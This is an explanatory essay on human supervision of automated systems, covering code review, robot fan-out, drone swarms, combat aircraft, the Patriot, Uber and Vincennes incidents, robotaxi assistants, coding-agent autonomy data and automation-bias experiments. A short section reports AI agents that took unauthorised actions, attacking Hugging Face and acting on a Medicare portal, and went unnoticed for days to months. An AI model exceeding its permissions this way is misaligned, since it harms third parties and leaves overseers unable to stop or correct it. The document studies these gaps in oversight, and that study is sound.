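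Studies of open-source projects differ on how often code skips review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests from people working with AI closed without explicit review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median project merged almost nothing without review. The second study calculates a rate for each project first so that the largest ones don't dominate, and this may explain some of the difference. Among projects that did skip reviews, 69% of AI agents' changes to tests were merged without one, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. These developers seem to use a rough form of confidence routing, with the type of change instead of a confidence score determining what they review.

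### Why more code has not meant as many more releases

Keeping people in the process limits the gains from AI, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives some idea of how much. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers added agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work alone. However, the number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished versions by only 30%.

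The explanation Demirer and colleagues propose is that people still do the later stages, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps, and that extra code is a poor substitute for this work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. For a single stage, with code *A* and human effort *H* given equal weight for illustration, this corresponds to

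$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If code *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1, output *Y* is also 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26% because human effort stays the same.

The study infers this bottleneck from the pattern of results and doesn't measure how long reviews take. Developers might also have put more into each release, in which case counting releases understates their output. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew but their total use didn't, so some of the extra software may not have been worth releasing.

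For a manager who believes human review is the bottleneck, the obvious way to ship more is to remove that review. The company in He and colleagues' study partly did this. The benefit shows up in the next monthly count of merged changes, while any damage may take much longer to appear.

### Whether a reviewer can afford to refuse

Reviewers have their own version of *r* and *L*. They can approve the machine's recommendation with a click, but rejecting it can mean reading the file, writing a justification and falling behind. They may never learn whether the extra work was worth it.

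Quotas make it harder for reviewers to disagree with a machine's recommendation. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. For other work, dashboards from early 2022 listed an expected time of four minutes for an advance approval and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge, according to a ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. At four minutes per case, a doctor who spends twenty minutes on a difficult one falls four cases behind. Day, a doctor quoted in the article, recalled colleagues objecting that they couldn't do the cases in four minutes, "Not if you want to do a good job".

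NaviHealth's target of keeping stays within 1% of nH Predict's estimate tied staff more directly to the machine's answer. If the target applied to each patient, a prediction of 20 days would leave less than five hours of leeway. If it applied to an average, an employee could approve a longer stay for one patient but would have to offset it with shorter stays for others. Either way, staff who often disagreed with nH Predict in the patient's favour would miss the target, even if they were always right.

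The pressure was milder at the software company, but the official measure of success was still the number of merged pull requests. A reviewer who held up a bad change lowered that number, at least for a while, and the measure did not count faults that reviewers kept from reaching customers.

Pay and discipline are difficult to study from outside because companies keep the records private. In the UnitedHealth case, the court has ordered the company to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. The documents go back to November 2017, before nH Predict came into use, so they could show whether incentives changed then. The company must also produce its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, but not the source code. The personnel records are probably more useful than the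 code would have been for judging whether a doctor could refuse to follow the software.

Liability can lead a company to check more recommendations by making it bear the customer's loss. If a court made an insurer repay every wrong refusal, and not just those that patients appealed, the insurer would move from the lower rows of the table to the top one, where even a model that is 98% sure needs a human check. But the insurer would have to pay for a doctor's time to examine the claim only if the court required proof of the examination. If a signature were enough, the insurer could comply in 1.2 seconds.

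## Supervising machines that act on their own

When a person has to approve every action, a machine can act only as often as the person can review its actions. Organisations that find this too slow can drop the approvals. The person then sets a goal, watches the machine pursue it and steps in if something goes wrong. Engineers call this "supervisory control", and they use the term "management by exception" for stepping in only when there is a problem. Sheridan and Verplank's robot arm worked this way in the 1970s.

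The machine is autonomous under the do-nothing test, and its supervisor is on the loop. Supervision works only if the supervisor can notice a problem and act before it causes harm.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once the fan-out. It depends on two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. The formula is

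$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1.$$

If a delivery robot works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, it takes up one minute of the operator's time in every ten. One person can therefore supervise 9/1 + 1 = 10 robots.

That leaves the operator no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. With a 70% ceiling, the operator can supervise at most seven robots.

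The formula also assumes that the robots need help one at a time. If two get stuck together, one has to wait, and a robot waits longer still if the operator hasn't noticed that it is stuck. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1.$$

With 2 minutes of waiting for each interaction, the number of robots one person can handle falls from 10 to 9/3 + 1 = 4. Making the robots more independent raises this number, but less so when the operator has to wait. If each robot could run alone for 59 minutes, one person could handle 60 of them without any waiting, but only about 21 with the same two-minute wait. Cummings and Mitchell intend the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a real operator could manage.

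Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that appears to be performing well because it is quickly approaching its target, but it is driving into a dead end and will soon have to back out. In their experiments, users often noticed such problems before the robot did and intervened early. Designers can also increase neglect time just by slowing the robot down, which doesn't help when the job requires speed.

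In practice, how long an operator leaves a robot unattended depends on how long they believe it can manage alone. An overconfident operator will take on more robots than the formula allows, and some will go wrong while nobody is watching. The number of robots a person commands therefore shows how widely they have spread their attention, but not whether it is enough to supervise the robots.

### Four drones and a thirty-second veto

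Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting in a simulation where twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four drones attacking air defences. The operators had to change the drones' initial flight plan when threats or targets moved. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. The simplest version showed the schedule as a table, the next drew it as a timeline, and another also recommended changes. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

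Most of the drones' waiting happened because the operator hadn't realised that they needed attention. They lost an average of 264 seconds this way, compared with 82 seconds while the operator worked out and entered a solution and only 35 seconds in queues. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the proportions matter more than the seconds. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

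Including all this waiting cut the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67%. The drop was 36% in the version with the veto, so automating the shots reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Operators whose software recommended schedule changes struggled most. The recommendations were meant to reduce their workload, but when the operators had nothing else to do, they kept using them to try to improve the future schedule and lost track of what their drones were currently doing.

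Three people used each version, so the differences between versions could easily be due to who happened to get which. The study measured how long drones waited for help, and didn't test whether operators would veto a shot at the wrong target. An operator who helps waiting drones quickly might still fail to veto a bad shot, because a drone about to hit the wrong building may show no sign of needing help.

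### One commander and a hundred robots

A much larger test took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. It was the last field exercise of OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms of small drones and ground robots for urban operations. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

The commander viewed a three-dimensional model of the town from above through a virtual-reality headset. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan that assigned groups of robots to jobs such as surveying a building. The commander launched parts of the plan and added new orders as information came in. Software could choose which robots to send, and the robots planned their own routes. Adams compares this with a quarterback choosing a play, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise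 a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*.

Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. It counted 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) reached that level. The share rose to 16% during a 35-minute period when invited visitors were watching and the team was trying to keep as many robots moving as possible. The longest continuous overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. It came after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active and which drones needed new batteries.

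The true frequency of overload could be higher or lower than 3%. The researchers couldn't measure visual workload because the headset had no eye tracker and no room for one. Instead, they used an average from a model of one person supervising one drone, which stayed the same however many robots were on the display. This may have led them to underestimate overload, since watching many robots is mainly a visual job, and one commander attributed 35% of overall workload to it. On the other hand, stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload, and the commanders usually rated their own workload lower than the algorithm did.

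The two commanders had both helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Other people swapped batteries, watched for safety problems and passed on messages, and a team member often told the commander which orders to issue. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the work into five roles and had a separate operator, rather than the swarm commander, command the robots directly. Some of the hundred robots were simulated. On the day of the visit, the commander deployed 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the total passed 100 only after simulated ones joined.

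The commanders had much more to do when they could no longer rely on the automation. In some sessions the software assigned real and simulated drones to the same job, so one commander had to pick out simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake might endanger the safety crew on the launch area. The commander described feeling "red lined". At other times the commander kept issuing orders even though the robots' position reports arrived at least half a minute late, and said afterwards, "We were flying blind."

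The exercise is good evidence that one trained person can direct a swarm, but weaker evidence that the person can catch its mistakes. Printed markers stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives, and each robot looked up a marker's meaning in a table, so the commander never had to decide whether a robot had mistaken a civilian for a fighter. Looking at each of 100 robots for even five seconds would take more than eight minutes, and some of the drones' batteries lasted only ten minutes.

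### Combat aircraft that wait for permission to fire

The US Air Force is about to introduce this kind of supervision in its fighter squadrons. "Collaborative combat aircraft" is its official name for uncrewed "loyal wingmen". It now plans to have at least 500 of them by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). The previous goal was just over 150 by the end of the decade, according to a Vietnamese news item, *Không quân Mỹ đặt mục tiêu có ít nhất 500 UAV* (Báo Mới). In June 2026 the Air Force ordered production of two models, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. It also awarded contracts for the software that will fly the missions (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*).

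On 15 July 2026, an FQ-44 prototype fired a live air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article for investors, says that Anduril's software received the target data and a human operator then authorised the shot. The Air Force says only a person can ever authorise releasing a weapon. So a person must approve any shot (in the loop) but at most supervises the flying (on the loop).

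The aircraft fired a real missile at a digital target, so the test showed that it could carry out an authorised shot, but nobody had to distinguish an enemy fighter from an airliner. In combat, the person authorising the shot would probably judge a distant aircraft from sensor data that the software had already processed, much as a commander using Maven judges an analyst's record.

An early Air Force planning figure of 1,000 uncrewed aircraft assumed two for each of 500 crewed fighters. A fighter pilot has little attention to spare for supervising even two. Olsen and Goodrich calculate the share of a person's time that one robot takes up as interaction time divided by the sum of interaction time and neglect time. If a combat aircraft needed one minute of attention in every ten, two of them would take 20% of the pilot's time. A pilot who could spare only 5% in a dogfight could not supervise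 even one.

### Drones that finish an attack after the link is lost

An aircraft that needs permission to fire can't attack when it is cut off from its operator. In Ukraine, where both sides constantly jam radio signals, that requirement would make many drones useless. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching its video, which often breaks up in the last part of the dive, when the drone is close to the ground or near a jammer.

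The usual solution is terminal guidance, in which the operator finds a target and marks it on the screen, and software then tracks it in the image and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. If the estimate is right, the gain explains why Ukrainian units want the technology. But a success rate doesn't show how often the drones hit something other than the marked target.

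By the time a drone loses its link, the operator has decided which object to attack and that it is a lawful target. The decision to strike can also be minutes old if the target has hardly moved. Without the link, the operator can no longer change the decision. A drone that loses its link 1,000 metres from a truck and flies at 20 metres a second will arrive 50 seconds later. In that time, soldiers could climb out of the truck with their hands up, a civilian car could pull alongside, or the software could start tracking the wrong vehicle.

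The operator is therefore in the loop while choosing the target, on the loop while the video lasts, and out of the loop once the link fails, even though a person ordered the attack.

Defenders of terminal guidance can reasonably compare it with artillery. A gunner can't recall a shell either, and a shell that misses may fall on people nobody aimed at. A drone that follows the marked truck may well be more precise. The comparison is weaker when the truck passes several similar ones, because the drone might switch to one of them and a shell can't. It would not hold at all for a drone that searched for a new target after losing contact, because the operator would have chosen only an area and a type of target, and nobody would have looked at the particular vehicle it hit.

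### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, a US air-defence system, is designed for attacks that leave little time for discussion. It tracks and classifies objects, then recommends or carries out a launch, depending on its mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard.

Cummings later wrote that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The crew that hit the Tornado seems to have had longer. According to the British board of inquiry, they had about a minute to decide whether to engage. Their system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and it appeared to be coming straight at them. They checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, but got no reply. The inquiry found that crews had learned to react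 quickly, engage early and trust the system.

It also found that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, and the airmen would have survived. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting might have killed the crew. To use the veto well, the crew needed an independent reason to doubt the label, and both pieces of evidence they had wrongly suggested a missile.

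Friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles, which made errors more likely to be fatal. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot units had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so almost a third of the alarms would be for friendly aircraft. A crew expecting a heavy missile attack could not tell that from one symbol on a screen. The task force wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

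### The safety driver in Tempe

A supervisor watching only one machine can still fail. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour and was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept changing the label. Each time it did, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict where she would go. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

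Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked away for about a third of the trip. It judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or make the crash less severe, and named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

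The Board also criticised how Uber had set up the job. The company had removed the second person from each test car a few months earlier. It recorded its drivers on video but seldom checked the recordings. It also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly to stop the two systems from interfering with each other.

The fan-out formula would not have shown the risk of this crash. A car that runs for an hour before it needs help has a long average neglect time, but that average doesn't measure how quickly the driver must respond when something goes wrong. Vasquez had about five seconds, and the software used nearly all of them before it alerted her. A safety driver in that position can't wait for the machine to report an exception and has to watch the road as closely as someone who is driving.

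### Remote assistants for robotaxis

Robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel, and people in offices assist the cars remotely. In February 2026 Waymo, the largest American operator, told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time. Its fleet had about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 for each assistant on duty.

Waymo's assistants advise its cars but don't drive them. When a car meets something it can't interpret, such as a confusing lane closure, it sends an assistant a question with images of the scene. The assistant might confirm that the road is closed or suggest a way around, and the car's software decides whether to use the answer. The car itself steers and brakes, so a slow connection can't delay a swerve.

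An assistant therefore could not have saved Herzberg. A car that confidently mistakes a person for an empty road does not request help, and confidence routing has the same weakness. Waymo's ratio of assistants to cars is reasonable for answering requests, but it would leave far too few assistants to watch for dangers the cars had missed.

One assistant can cover 43 cars if each needs help for no more than 1/43 of the time, about 84 seconds an hour, and the requests never overlap. Figures from Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi business, suggest how much spare capacity is needed. In 2023 Cruise said its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time, which in theory allows 25 to 50 cars per assistant, but it employed one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

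During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm, and the rush of requests created a backlog. Some cars stood still and added to the congestion. If 43 cars each send one assistant a 30-second question at the same moment, the last car waits 21 minutes, even though the same assistant might hardly be busy on an ordinary day.

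### How people supervise coding agents

Users of AI agents choose how closely to supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to show how these choices change. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. Users can switch on auto-approval, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop, and they can interrupt the agent while it works.

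New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. They broke into about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the agent's start until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.)

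Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than checking each step. That is plausible, and it fits how people manage colleagues they know well. But interruptions would probably rise even if users were watching less closely, because someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone using auto-approval has to interrupt. For example, a cautious user might refuse an action in seven turns out of 100 and interrupt another five, while an experienced user only interrupts, and does so in nine. The experienced user interrupts more often but stops the agent in nine turns rather than 12.

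Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. If that figure is right, many users may have switched to auto-approval because they were already approving nearly everything. But a high approval rate doesn't show whether they were still reading the requests. Examining the requests they refused would help to settle that.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had already received enough help. So at most about half of the interruptions clearly responded to a problem with the agent's work. Claude itself sorted the reasons, and Anthropic's staff could not read the conversations to check its work because of privacy limits.

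Most turns leave little to supervise, as the median lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, before falling somewhat. Users are unlikely to watch these long turns in full, and an unnoticed mistake may have the most time to spread in them.

Across the wider range of agents that Anthropic's customers build, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes unworkable when there are many steps. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, but that is still 8,000 in every million, and Anthropic can't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

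#### Long tasks still need people

Evidence from OpenAI suggests that agents still depend on this supervision for longer jobs. In September 2026 the company reported that over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. If agents attempted 100 tasks of this length and completed 60, but people had to step in on 35 of those, the agents completed only 25 without help. The 60% success rate would then describe agents and people working together, and agents working alone could not be expected to match it.

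Like a correction log, the figure leaves out errors that everyone missed. An intervention could also be anything from a one-line clarification to an hour of repairs, which greatly affects how many agents one person can supervise. For a six-hour task, the fan-out formula gives 360 agents per person if the task needs one minute of help, but only six if it needs an hour.

### How long unauthorised actions went unnoticed

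Helping a stuck agent is easier than noticing one that is doing something it shouldn't, because a stuck agent usually stops or asks. Two incidents in 2026 show roughly how long the second, more dangerous problem can last.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face therefore knew of the damage before the people running the agents knew that the agents had caused it.

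In the other case, an agent took unauthorised actions on a Medicare portal on 18 June, and the people responsible learned of them in August, 44 to 74 days later.

Each of these delays is a longer version of the one Cummings and Mitchell measured in their simulation, the time between a machine needing attention and its operator realising it. Their operators, who had four drones on two screens, took minutes to notice. The comparison is loose, because a drone circling over the wrong place is visible on a map, while an agent's actions may be a few lines in a very long record. In both cases, though, a person can't veto an action they don't know about. At Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, the agents had finished before anyone in charge could have stopped them.

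Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and both were eventually discovered. Incidents that nobody has noticed are missing from the figures, so if there are many of them, the true delays are longer than the known ones suggest. The usual delay could also be much shorter, if companies find almost everything within hours and these two cases were exceptions. To find out, a company could have a few agents take harmless but forbidden actions at random times, without telling the supervisors, and record how long each action goes unnoticed.

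## Why people miss machine errors or reject sound advice

A supervisor with enough time and a clear display can still miss a machine's mistake. Psychologists often attribute this to automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting sound machine advice.

At least four mechanisms lead people to miss machine errors or reject sound advice. An analyst may accept a box in which the software has labeled a tractor as a rocket launcher, or overlook a real launcher because the software didn't mark it. The analyst's attention may drift after weeks in which nearly every box was right. An absurd mistake may also lead the analyst to ignore the software from then on, even when it is right. Telling analysts to distrust the boxes might keep them from mistaking a tractor for a launcher, but it won't help them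 find an unmarked launcher and could make them ignore sound warnings.

Some bad approvals have institutional rather than psychological causes. Some reviewers, reportedly including naviHealth's staff, risk discipline if they disagree with the machine. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if senior officers set procedures telling soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers, not with a biased operator.

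### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reported the founding experiment on automation bias. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when any of four gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said that the other instruments were always right.

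In an experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, some students had an aid that failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. These students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauges or the map contradicted them. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

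The students didn't check the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so they expected errors about three times as often as they occurred. Excessive faith in the aid therefore doesn't explain why they didn't check, and a warning that a machine is fallible may do little by itself.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. They got about 11 more right on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where the aid failed. The aid is worth using if all the events are equally important, but not if the 12 are engine fires.

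Professional pilots made similar mistakes, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them still shut the engine down, but later wrote in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

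Skitka suggested that people make these errors because they prefer the option that takes the least mental effort, tend to slack off when they share a task, and may treat a computer as an authority. Aviation Today adds self-doubt, since a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume that the computer has information he missed. The experiment shows that people make these errors, but not which explanation is right. It also doesn't show whether the students failed to look at the gauges or looked and discounted what they saw.

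Following a wrong prompt and missing an unannounced event seem to be separate problems. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people working alone with two-person crews. Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but not the number of unannounced events they missed. Crews were as likely as individuals to make either kind of error. Training probably helped only with wrong instructions because they gave people something specific to check. To catch events the software missed, people would have had to keep watching everything themselves, and the aid was meant to reduce that work.

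### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), concluded that attention plays a central part in both complacency (monitoring an automated system too little) and automation bias. Complacency appears mainly when people have other tasks to do at the same time. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't overcome it. A reliable machine seldom seems to need attention, so people with several tasks naturally spend less time monitoring it.

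If a machine is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer who sees 200 cases a day has 20 errors a day to find. If it is wrong in 0.1%, the reviewer has to check about 1,000 cases, or five days' work, to find one error. Each check that finds nothing makes the next one feel less worthwhile. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

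A more reliable machine is harder to correct, even for a reviewer whose attention never fades. Suppose each case has a yes-or-no answer, and the reviewer independently gets 90% of cases right. The table shows the results over 1,000 cases.

| Machine's accuracy | Disagreements | Reviewer is right | Machine is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 260 | 180 | 80 |
| 90% | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| 99% | 108 | 9 | 99 |

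The reviewer is right in about 69% of disagreements with the 80% machine, but in only 8% with the 99% machine. Reviewers who learn that their objections are usually mistaken will stop making them, and the nine errors they spotted will go through. Deferring to the machine is a reasonable response to these odds, not laziness. To do better, the reviewer needs evidence that can settle the disagreement, such as the patient's file or data from another sensor.

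A better machine can leave fewer errors overall even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If a machine makes 100 errors and a reviewer catches 60 of them, 40 remain. If a better machine makes ten and the reviewer catches only two, eight remain. But an organisation that assumes the reviewer will still catch 60% would expect only four. It would also be poorly prepared if conditions changed, such as the weather in the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises, and the machine became less accurate while reviewers were still used to agreeing with it.

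Reviewers may also let a machine's mistake stand because they expect less blame for that than for wrongly overriding the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same.

### Rejecting advice that is right

People can also trust a machine too little, especially after they have seen it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked volunteers, who could earn money for accurate forecasts, to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's on questions such as how well business students would do. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even though it was generally more accurate than people. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the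 same mistake.

Rejecting a machine's advice counts as aversion only if the advice is sound. Special operators in Somalia found Project Maven's early algorithms useless and disconnected them, so their distrust seems to have been justified. But refusing to try a much better version years later because of that experience would be aversion.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that human oversight can itself introduce errors and biases. The usual military example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had recognised the flight as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overruled it.

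The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower version of this account. Aegis recorded an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code. The ship fired at the airliner about seven minutes after it took off, while also fighting Iranian gunboats. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack led the crew to distort the information unconsciously.

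The Vincennes crew acted against correct information from their system, but not necessarily because they distrusted it. Some of them seem to have misread the data or heard the wrong reading from a colleague. The case shows that people can override good data, but it is weaker evidence that they do so out of aversion to machines. It also shows the limits of a general instruction to be sceptical of machines. More scepticism might have saved the Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003, but the Vincennes crew needed to pay more attention to their system's data.

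### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to advice in a simple military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents had to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

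After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right.

How likely people were to change their answer after advice from an AI depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The probability was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. In their view, complete beginners are wary of AI, people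 with some knowledge rely on it too much, and experts know when to question it.

However, the study measured how often people changed their answers, not how often they changed them for the worse. Changing an answer can be sensible, especially for someone who is bad at the task, and respondents averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. Only 25 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly, so there are few people at the expert end of the curve. The curve is decent evidence that reliance on AI varies with background, but it only weakly supports the claim that people in the middle are the most biased.

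### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They then separated good changes from bad ones.

The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which enough of the aircraft was visible for respondents to check the advice against a guide.

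| Result | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% (20 trials) | 9.0% (143 trials) |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% (229 trials) | 45.1% (718 trials) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two pairs of rates for following wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public are shares of all the trials analysed, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. The 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public come from a separate analysis of 870 trials, from both groups combined, in which the advice was wrong, and are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and beliefs about AI. In both analyses, the cadets followed wrong advice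 less than half as often as the public.

The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to accept, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The figures suggest that both groups rejected good advice in nearly half of all trials, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was more common than automation bias. But the analysis covers 516 trials, which is almost all of the roughly 519 easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 cadets played five easier rounds each, with advice in about 44% of rounds).

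This is a problem because the study defines following advice as switching to it. A cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI gave the same one may have counted as rejecting right advice. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right. If their first answers in the 516 trials were equally accurate, about 119 were wrong, and right advice contradicted only about 60 of those. Time pressure probably made their first answers worse, but it would have had to make them much worse to explain 229 rejections. The true rate of aversion may therefore be far lower than 44%.

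Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of the experiment, which can't show whether someone who keeps an answer distrusts the AI or is just confident.

The definition also affects the rates for following wrong advice, because people whose first answer was wrong had no right answer to give up. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, cadets who started with a right answer followed wrong advice about 11% of the time (8.3 / 0.77). The same calculation gives 35% for the matched public, who got only 52% of practice rounds right. The cadets' advantage could therefore be larger than the published figures suggest. But people who are guessing have little reason to keep a right answer, so part of the difference may reflect skill at recognising aircraft. Practice scores did not predict the errors in the adjusted analysis, which is some evidence against this explanation.

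Another result supports the view that the cadets judged the advice more carefully. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. Matched members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases.

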